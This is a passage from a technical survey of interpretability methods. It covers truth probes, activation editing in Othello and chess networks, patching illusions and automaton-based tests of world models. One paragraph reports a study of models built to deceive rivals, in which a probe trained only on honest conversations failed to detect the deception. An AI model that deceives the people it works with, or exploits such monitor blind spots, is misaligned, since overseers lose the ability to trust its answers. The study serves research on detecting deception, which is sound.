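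The same baseline can weaken claims about much less tangible properties, such as emotions. Other researchers had found directions for emotions in a language model using stories whose writer was not allowed to name the emotion. Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on similar stories about twelve emotions, and they identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time. A story about grief that never uses the word "grief" can still contain many words that usually appear near it.

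### Searching for truth without labels

Probes for whether a statement is true face a similar difficulty, because a probe could get the same score by detecting any property that coincides with truth on the test statements. A fair set of labels is also harder to find, because people label some false statements as true and nobody knows the answer to many interesting questions.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has three steps:

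1. Turn each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the activations for both.
2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and make this loss as small as possible on average:

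[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe for giving two probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give the minimum of zero. The loss does not determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", so Burns and colleagues scored whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

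Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that each answer came up equally often, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. The method therefore seemed able to detect what a model encodes even when the model's output is false.

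Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out truth. For any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter k, a probe can output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero, so a probe for the letter k achieves the lowest possible loss.

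A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are not exactly 0 or 1. We can take any probe and replace each probability p with 1 − p on whichever questions we like. The answers to those questions reverse, but the loss stays the same. (This holds for a slightly corrected version of the loss, which treats high and low probabilities alike.)

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe might be unable to express most of these features, and training might happen to favour truth. They therefore checked what the method finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights:

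- **Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word every time.
- **A stated opinion.** They inserted a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review.
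- **An implied opinion.** The prompt contained examples in which Alice classified texts by topic and was wrong only about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for new texts about companies and did well on other topics. These probes differed from the successful ones only in their random starting weights.

Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right answers and CCS had found something else. Farquhar and colleagues think that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent. As evidence, they show that it usually agrees with a standard method that looks for the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency. They also caution that the probe in the second experiment may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, without any representation of what Alice thinks.

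*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to repair CCS with a different normalisation. This might remove distractions such as "Banana", but it is hard to see how it could stop the probe from picking up other people's beliefs. Representing what various groups believe would help a model predict internet text, and those beliefs also satisfy the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

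### Negated statements

Labels rule out features such as "Banana" but not properties that coincide with truth in the training statements. In Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, probes trained on affirmative sentences were much less accurate on sentences containing "not". At three layers of LLaMA-30B, accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts and 37% to 41% on their negations, which is worse than guessing. A probe that detected only whether the words in a sentence belong together would ignore the "not", so it would be wrong about a negated sentence whenever it was right about the original, and would score about 18% on the negations. The actual probes scored higher than that, so perhaps they had learned a mixture of this property and something closer to truth.

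After Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, the probes still classified only 53% to 60% of the negated facts correctly.

They also tried CCS on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers the probes had learned to detect negation, which the normalisation was meant to prevent. Their average output was at least 0.97 for sentences without "not" and at most 0.04 for sentences with it.

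Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not remove the difficulty entirely. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and nearly all such statements are also easy to verify, commonly believed or accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would also score well. Requiring the probe's probabilities to be consistent would not rule out such properties either. For example, the probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, always equals 1.

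### Evidence for a general direction of truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) answered part of this criticism with simpler and more varied statements. They wrote sets of sentences about which city is in which country, which of two numbers is larger and what Spanish words mean, along with negated or opposite versions. In the two larger of the three LLaMA-2 models they studied, true and false statements formed clearly separate groups along the main directions of variation in each set.

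Their most persuasive result is that the probes transfer between subjects. Probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two sets share very little vocabulary, so word associations of the kind that locate cities cannot easily explain this result.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes detect probable text instead of truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which would make the sentence false. Truth and probability are therefore negatively correlated in the negated statements, at −0.63 for cities and −0.89 for Spanish words. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on such datasets, so the truth probes must have relied on something other than probability.

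Their results also suggest why negation is so difficult for probes. In the middle layers of the 13-billion-weight model, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is nearly perpendicular to the one for their negations. Marks and Tegmark propose that the model represents both truth and close association, such as the link between Beijing and China. Association is a sign of truth in "Beijing is in China" but of falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". A probe trained only on affirmative statements will use both features, but association no longer helps when the training data include negations. Consistent with this, probes trained on both kinds of statement did better on other subjects.

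The separation between true and false statements also depends on the model. In the 13-billion-weight model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate along opposite directions, but in the largest model they share a common direction. More capable models generally seem to have a more consistent direction of truth, particularly for negated statements. *Truth is Universal*, which responds to Levinstein and Herrmann's results, reports a classifier that correctly classifies 94% of simple statements.

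Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from properties such as "commonly believed". A model that represented only common belief would pass their tests about as often as one that represented truth. The tests therefore can't establish that the direction they found represents truth. They are much better evidence for the weaker claim that the direction represents something more general than vocabulary, grammar or probability.

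### Whether activations reveal more than answers

To separate truth from common belief, researchers need questions on which the two differ. TruthfulQA has many such questions because it was built around popular misconceptions. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used it with two tests of science and general knowledge, ARC-Challenge and MMLU. They took 50 questions with known answers, averaged the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers, and used that direction to choose answers to new questions. In five models of up to 8 billion weights, this beat choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, by up to 32 percentage points on the two knowledge tests and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA.

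These gaps are large, but the comparison was uneven. The direction used 50 labelled examples while the models' answers used none, and an answer's probability depends on its wording as well as its correctness. On TruthfulQA, where the gap was largest, the direction might also be detecting how people phrase misconceptions.

The study also found that the directions for the three benchmarks were nearly perpendicular in two of three models, and that a direction from ARC-Challenge did not work on TruthfulQA. This is evidence against a single truth direction in those models. But Armstrong and colleagues compared answers to questions, while Marks and Tegmark used complete statements, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

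*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests such claims against a simple baseline, a classifier that uses only ten features of the visible text. When models wrote their own answers, this classifier predicted correctness at least as well as probes on the activations. To rule out such textual clues, the paper used a task much like the walker on the grid, in which an ant makes a series of moves and a sentence states where it ends up. The false end points were the true end points of other paths, so the sentence alone did not indicate whether it was true. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, a probe scored 0.70 for short paths, compared with 0.59 for a score taken from the model's output. For paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. Activations can therefore provide more information than the output does, but in this task the difference was modest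 and almost disappeared on the long paths.

A probe can also predict a model's errors by recognising hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested probes early in a model's reasoning, before it had produced an answer. For predictions across different questions, the activations added little to a baseline that included difficulty. They still helped to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain.

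A poor result can also mislead, since researchers may have applied the probe at the wrong token. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next move as it navigated a grid. A linear probe was right 66% of the time at random points in the model's reasoning and 75% of the time at points where the activations favoured words about direction.

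A truth probe may also track the answer a model is currently giving instead of a stable belief. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that in conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how a probe's training data can produce this effect. It used models that answer allies truthfully and deceive rivals. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't separate the true answer from the answer the model is about to give, because the two are always the same in those conversations. Such a probe was almost always wrong when the model deceived a rival. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the truth every time, so the activations still contained that information. However, the information had little influence on the output. In one model, pushing the activations along the second probe's direction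 made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

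## Changing a represented game board to see whether the network uses it

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the rest of the network ignores. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether the language model BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it by deleting that information and checking how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the directions it relied on from the activations. They repeated this with a new probe trained on the remaining activations until no linear probe did noticeably better than always giving the most common answer.

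The table gives results for BERT's final activations. Word prediction starts at 94% because the word being predicted was visible in the input. The last column shows the results of deleting the same number of directions at random.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
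| Whether a word ends a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell where phrases end, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. BERT might still use it in an earlier layer. When the word was hidden from BERT, the same deletion lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%. The row for grammatical relations shows why the comparison with random deletions is necessary. Deleting that property removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 dimensions would ruin the predictions. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

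A network can contain unused information that was there before training. The experiment that Belinkov describes is from *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020), which trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences. Probes could still tell past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The networks had started with ready-made word vectors. In a related test with random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. All of Othello-GPT's weights start out random, so it can't have inherited the board in this way, but it could still compute a board that it doesn't use.

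### Editing Othello-GPT's board

Li and colleagues first had to find the board's representation in the network's activations. The table shows the share of squares that their probes got wrong at the best layer for each network.

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 112,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

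A linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Adding a hidden layer to the probe made a large difference for the trained networks and almost none for the untrained one. The extra layer therefore can't compute the board from whatever information about the moves a random network preserves.

Memorisation can't explain the network's legal moves either. Li and colleagues trained a copy without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. On games the copy had never seen, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

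They then edited the board as follows:

1. Run the network on the first part of a game as far as layer 4, and choose a square to change, such as E6 from white to black.
2. Take the activations at the latest move and adjust them in small steps until the probe reports a black disc on E6. If x is the list of activations, B′ the altered board and L the probe's error when B′ is the right answer, each step is x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where α sets the size of the step. Training a probe works in the same way, except that here the probe stays fixed and the activations change.
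3. Compute the next layer. This layer also draws on the activations at earlier moves, which still fit the old board, so it partly undoes the edit. Repeat step 2 there and at each later layer.
4. If the altered board has N legal moves, take the network's N most probable moves. Count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

Compared with the legal moves on the altered board, the edited network's predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions. Without the edit, the average was 2.68. Each illegal move among the top N predictions displaces a legal one and therefore counts as two errors, so the edited network predicted about one illegal move per 17 positions.

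If changing the represented board makes the network predict moves that fit the new board, that is much better evidence that the network uses the board than the probe's accuracy is, because the edit is designed only to change the board and contains no information about which moves should follow.

### Mine and theirs

The failure of linear probes seemed to show that Othello-GPT stores the board in a complicated code. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the labels were to blame. The network predicts moves for both players, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). With these labels, a linear probe got 99.6% of squares right at the best layer, compared with 75.0% for a linear probe trained on black and white. Always guessing the most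 common content of each square at each stage of the game gives 61.8%. (Their probes on an untrained network scored below 40%, less than always answering "empty" would, so guessing is the more useful baseline.)

The first labels failed because a disc's color depends on the product of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. The four combinations of m and t are the corners of a square, and the two black ones lie on a diagonal, so no straight line can separate them from the two white ones. A linear probe for "black" therefore fails even if the activations contain both m and t perfectly, while a probe with a hidden layer can learn the product.

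Miller objected to measures of truthlikeness because their rankings can depend on the choice of variables. Here the choice of labels determined whether a linear probe found a board at all, even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a model, since the network may represent the same facts in different variables from the ones the researcher chose.

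The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the activations at each layer. Flipping a disc this way led to 0.10 errors on average, about the same as with the earlier method, and removing a disc led to 0.02. The unedited network had about 2.7 errors in both cases. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the network seems to use some information about which discs just flipped as well as the current board.

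The represented board doesn't explain all of the network's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probe gets the whole board right with the first layer at which the network predicts all the legal moves correctly. From about move 30, the moves are often right at an earlier layer than the board, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. This was also true when the probe had to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Late in the game, most of the few remaining empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to predict them. Editing the represented board still worked in this part of the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network may use both a shortcut and the board, perhaps producing a rough prediction in the early layers and correcting it in later ones.

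Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report that the models learned very similar board features. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier work. The similarity makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to one network design, but it doesn't show whether any of the networks uses the board features it learned.

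### A chess network trained on human games

Both sets of edits succeeded on a network trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the network trained on human Othello games. Karvonen suspected that this network had been trained on too few games, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games. These networks read the record of a game one character at a time and predict the next character. The larger of two networks produced legal moves 99.8% of the time.

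For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece belonging to either player. It was right for 99.6% of squares, while a probe of an untrained network was right for 74.7%. Even so, if errors on different squares were independent, the first probe would get all 64 squares right only about 77% of the time (0.996⁶⁴).

To test whether the network uses the represented board, Karvonen found a piece the network was about to move, subtracted the probe's direction for that piece on that square from the network's activations, and sampled five new moves. Over 5,000 positions, 92.0% of these moves were legal on a board without the piece. Without the edit, 40.5% were, mostly because the network still moved that piece.

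After the edit, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on the altered board and 85.4% on the original, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered board. In Karvonen's example, deleting a pawn on C2 allows the queen to move there. Merely discouraging the network from moving the pawn would not produce such moves, so the edit must have changed something about the board the network uses. It was not a clean change, because the probe's readings for other pawns also became less distinct.

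The same network encodes how strong the players are, presumably because strong and weak players choose different moves. A probe separated players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen added the direction for high skill to the activations and had the network play a chess program in games that began with 20 random moves. Its win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. The gain was much smaller in games from the normal starting position, from 69.6% to 72.3%.

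These results don't hold for every chess network, since most of those that Balogh and Jelasity trained did not use the board that a probe recovered. A successful edit is evidence about the edited network, and much weaker evidence about others trained on the same game.

### A board made from many local rules

Knowing that Othello-GPT uses a board doesn't tell us how it works out the board from the moves. In 2024, researchers found part of the answer in the single units with narrow rules that Mitchell describes. When a player moves on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one unit shifts the network's representation towards showing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is often right, because a move on A4 may trap the discs next to it. It is wrong if the move trapped discs along another line and left an opponent's disc on B4 or C4. Other units usually correct the mistake a few layers later.

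The network seems to choose moves in a similar way. Some units in the later layers respond almost perfectly to particular patterns of discs that make one move legal. Switching off a single such unit in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, so each unit seems to contribute a little. The researchers' best guess was that the network uses a collection of independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also contains a more general method.

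This is consistent with the claim that the network represents the board and uses it. That claim is about what the middle layers' activations encode and how later layers use them, and the edits support it however the earlier layers compute the board. But the finding weakens two stronger claims. One is that the network recovers the board exactly, since a collection of rules that are each usually right will probably fail in some rare positions. The other is that the network contains a general rule for flipping discs. The unit for A4 does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so the network has to learn the rule again for each place.

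It isn't clear that a network of this type could do much better. A person updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT, which has eight layers, would need up to 60 to do this, because activations pass only from lower layers to higher ones. It must do most of the work in parallel, and any fast parallel method may look like a long list of small checks. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs through such a list, and someone who saw only the checks might not guess that a short rule had generated them.

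Freeborn offers a reasonable way to describe cases like this. On his account, understanding comes in degrees, and a network can have a real but "fractured understanding" of a system, made up of fragments that are each reliable locally. On this view, we can judge how good Othello-GPT's model is from the local rules, and it falls somewhere between a list of memorised games and the rules of Othello.

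### How specific the predicted change is

A successful edit shows that some output depends on the direction the researcher changed, for the edits and outputs tested. This is the partial causal condition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. It is stronger evidence of a world model when the predicted change in output is more specific. In Othello, flipping one disc should add certain legal moves and remove others, and very few changes to the activations would produce exactly those moves by accident.

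The edits in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of Atari games, had a much less precise target. The study examined IRIS and DIAMOND, which learn to predict a game's next images so that another program can practise on the predictions. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to hit a ball, a linear probe on IRIS predicted the paddle's position with an R² above 0.999, and the ball's horizontal and vertical positions with R² values of 0.85 and 0.58.

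The paddle's score reveals little about the network, because a linear probe on the raw pixels reached 0.9989. The ball's score reveals more, because the same probe on the pixels did worse than guessing the mean. But most of the improvement over pixels comes from the component of IRIS that compresses each image. Its activations already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts what happens next added only 0.02.

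Zhang then pushed the activations of IRIS along the probes' directions and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger pushes changed them more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the system uses these representations. The test is too weak to support that conclusion, because a larger push along almost any direction should change the predictions more, unless that direction has no effect at all on later layers. Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measures only the size of the change. A better test would be to push the activations towards "ball further right" and check whether the ball appears further right in the predicted image.

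A failed edit can be misleading too. Nanda and colleagues found that their edits had little effect if they changed too few layers. Later layers may have recovered the old board from information the edit didn't change, or the network may have compensated for the damage in some other way. A researcher who edited only one layer might have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use the board.

### Edits that reach unusual states

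Half of the positions that Li and colleagues tested were boards that no legal game can produce. The edited network averaged 0.06 errors on these, compared with 2.59 without the edit, and did slightly better than on ordinary boards. A network that relied on looking up stored positions would have no match for these boards.

However, unusual activations may trigger parts of a network that it doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that an edit can then succeed for the wrong reason. The paper examines activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one input and replace some of its activations with those from another. If activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" make the network complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", they probably represent the Eiffel Tower's location. Researchers often replace only the part of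 the activations that lies along one direction.

Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is +1 when a certain square is black and −1 when it is white, but later layers ignore it. The second would change the network's moves if it were active, but it is 0 in every real game. So the network uses neither activation to represent the square. Now suppose we patch from a game where the square is black, (1, 0), into a game where it is white, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two games differ along v by 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1), which gives (0, 1). The second activation is now on, and the network's moves change as if the square had turned black.

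The diagonal direction correlates with the colour of the square, and changing it changes the output, so it passes both obvious tests. But the correlation comes entirely from a direction that later layers don't use, and the effect on the output comes from a "dormant" direction that is never active in real games.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen in the hidden units of a transformer's layers, because the next step ignores many combinations of those units. They found a case in a task where a language model has to continue a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". They searched for a direction that would change the answer and found one in a layer that earlier work had shown to contribute almost nothing to this task. The same mechanism may explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact by editing weights that don't seem to store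 it.

Calling such a direction an illusion is open to dispute, because one can also describe the layer as containing two representations of the same property whose effects normally cancel out, and the patch as disturbing that balance. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but find it implausible that nearly every layer of this kind would contain such a pair. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024, and Sutter and colleagues cite that reply among the counterarguments to such criticisms.

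Makelov and colleagues still see a use for patching. In the same task, they found a direction that seems to encode the order of the names, and they supported this with further evidence about how the network computes and uses it. The direction is in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, where they think misleading edits are less likely. The Othello and chess edits also change this stream.

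### Matching any algorithm to any network

The edits so far test one property at a time. To show that a network carries out a whole algorithm, researchers often use interchange interventions, a systematic form of patching. In one task that Sutter and colleagues study, the network is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the two answers.

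For the input (A, A, B, C), the algorithm's answer is "no" because the left pair is equal and the right pair is not. In the input (D, E, F, F), the left pair is unequal. If we transfer this intermediate result to the first input, the algorithm has two unequal pairs and its answer becomes "yes". The researchers make the corresponding transfer inside the network and check whether its answer also becomes "yes". The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such transfers for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

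To transfer an intermediate result from one input to another, researchers need to know where the network stores it. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the result. They convert the activations for both inputs, swap those coordinates, convert back and let the network finish. They train the map until the network's answers after a swap agree with the algorithm's. In most earlier work the map was linear, although the definition of a match doesn't require this.

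Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

1. **Countable inputs.** It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with all finite texts.
2. **No lost inputs.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
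4. **Enough room.** The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
5. **Success at the task.** The network gives the right answers.

The theorem covers any algorithm that solves the same task as the network. Roughly, it works because the activations identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can encode which inputs the researcher has combined. When the map converts the coordinates back, it can produce whatever activations lead to the algorithm's answer. The map is then doing the algorithm's computation, so the match gives no information about how the network solves the task. A very powerful probe raises the same problem, and intervening on the network doesn't remove it.

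The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training. They started with a small network trained on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the earlier layers well but the third layer much worse, which suggests that the result is located in particular layers. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most complex map reached over 80% accuracy on untrained copies of the network.

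The second experiment used the name-completion task and language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. The algorithm's one intermediate result is whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% on untrained models of every size, even though these models can't do the task and so don't satisfy the fifth assumption. Because untrained models pass this test perfectly, passing it isn't evidence that training produced the algorithm.

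Linear maps, by contrast, approached a perfect match on the largest model only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This makes linear maps seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a linear map may learn part of it.

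Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that a map found by training will work on new inputs. The trained maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but accuracy was low when the names in the test had not appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input therefore seems a good way to expose a map that performs the computation itself. The search for a map can also fail. For an algorithm that copies the first object before computing the answer, accuracy stayed at about 50% with every type of map, probably because even the most complex map was too small.

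The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem. Training adjusts an alignment map until the network gives the desired answers, so the map can learn to produce them. The Othello probes learned only from boards, and their training didn't reward directions that lead to the right moves. Li and colleagues chose the first layer to edit by comparing results, but that one choice could hardly supply the correct moves for 2,000 different boards. The edits also worked on unreachable boards, which serve much the same purpose as the unfamiliar names.

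## Testing a world model through sequences of moves

To use a probe or an edit, researchers have to find the right place in a network and describe the world in the right variables. They can instead ignore the activations and check whether the network's outputs are consistent with a correct model of the world. The simplest such test, which researchers have used on Othello and chess networks, checks whether the network's most probable move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a system with no model of the board can do almost perfectly on this test, and proposes stricter tests that use whole sequences of moves.

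### A world as a finite automaton

The definition covers any world that a deterministic finite automaton can describe. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, a finite list of moves, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and move. Illegal moves lead to a "reject" state that no move can leave. Othello fits this description, with the board and the player to move as the state. So does driving through a city, where the state is the current intersection and the destination, and the moves are turns.

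Let L^W(q) be the set of all move sequences that are legal from state q. Let L^m(s) be the set of all sequences that the network could produce after it has read the sequence s, which means that every move in them has a positive probability. The network recovers the automaton if

L^W(q) = L^m(s) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

This is exact recovery of both states and rules, although it ignores any difference between states that never affects which moves are legal.

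Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the automaton if and only if, after every legal sequence, it gives positive probability to all the legal next moves and to no others. In one direction, a sequence is legal when each move is legal in the state that the earlier moves lead to, so a network that identifies the legal moves correctly at every step also identifies the legal sequences correctly. The other direction holds because a single move is a sequence of length one.

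A network can make nearly exact predictions without having nearly recovered the world. Vafa and colleagues show this with a simplified version of Connect-4, in which two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full, and nobody wins. A move is legal if the column still has room, so only the number of discs in each column matters. If each column holds n discs, there are (n + 1)⁷ states.

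Suppose a program ignores the Connect Four board and always gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7. All its predictions are legal whenever no column is full. If the columns are n high, each can hold from 0 to n discs, so no column is full in (n/(n+1))⁷ of the possible combinations of column heights. That is 99.3% if the columns are 1,000 high, but only 34% if they are six high, as in the ordinary game. The program uses no information about either board, so the high score is entirely due to the height of the columns.

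### Compression and distinction

The stricter tests build on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. In the smallest automaton for a given set of legal sequences, any two states differ in what can legally follow, but the difference may appear only after several moves. Suppose the first column has one free place on board A and three on board B, and the other columns are empty. Every column is a legal next move on both boards, but the sequences "1, 1" and "1, 5, 1" are legal only on B.

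The Myhill–Nerode boundary is the set of sequences that tell two states apart with their last move and not before:

MNB(q₁, q₂) = all a₁…a_k that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, where a₁…a_j is legal from both for every j < k

For one pair of Connect-4 boards in the paper, the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

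A network has a boundary too. For two sequences s₁ and s₂, it consists of the shortest continuations that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Because real networks give every move some positive probability, Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its moves has a probability above a threshold ε, usually 1%. They then calculate two kinds of score:

- **Compression.** Take two sequences that lead to the same state, so that the true boundary is empty. The network scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both, and 0 otherwise.
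- **Distinction.** Take two sequences that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂. Precision is the share of the network's own boundary that is legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂.

The Connect-4 program accepts everything, so it has a recall of zero but would get a perfect compression score. A good compression score alone is therefore weak evidence of a world model. A system that treated every list of moves as a separate state could have high recall but a poor compression score.

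Nobody can check every continuation, so the researchers sample 30 complete ones after the first sequence and check them after the second. A single disagreement makes the compression score zero, so even rare errors can lower the average score considerably. If each continuation had 50 moves, there would be 1,500 checks, and independent errors at a rate of one in 2,200 checks would lower the average score to about 0.5.

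### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks that they trained on routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A training example gives the start and the destination, followed by a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", and never names the intersections in between. The start and end points came from real taxi rides for two of the three sets of routes:

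- **Shortest paths.** The shortest route for each ride (2.9 million routes).
- **Noisy shortest paths.** The shortest route after adding random delays to the streets, repeated with different delays (31 million routes).
- **Random walks.** Random legal turns from a random starting point (91 million routes).

Given new pairs of start and destination in the city, the networks produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97% of the time. The table gives their other scores. The probe is linear and predicts the current intersection from the network's last layer.

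| Network | Next turn valid | Probe correct | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figures are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on random walks distinguished different states almost without error, but half the time it accepted different continuations after two routes to the same state. Its compression score was 1.00 when the researchers compared only the next turn instead of whole continuations.

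They also tried to draw the map that each network's routes imply. Their algorithm follows a route along real streets until it reaches an impossible turn, then adds the false street that keeps as much of the remaining route valid as possible. The random-walk network's map contained streets that leave in one compass direction and lead in another, as well as many that would need flyovers. As a control, they took valid routes and corrupted random turns in some of them, matching the number of routes the network had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors can't explain the network's strange map.

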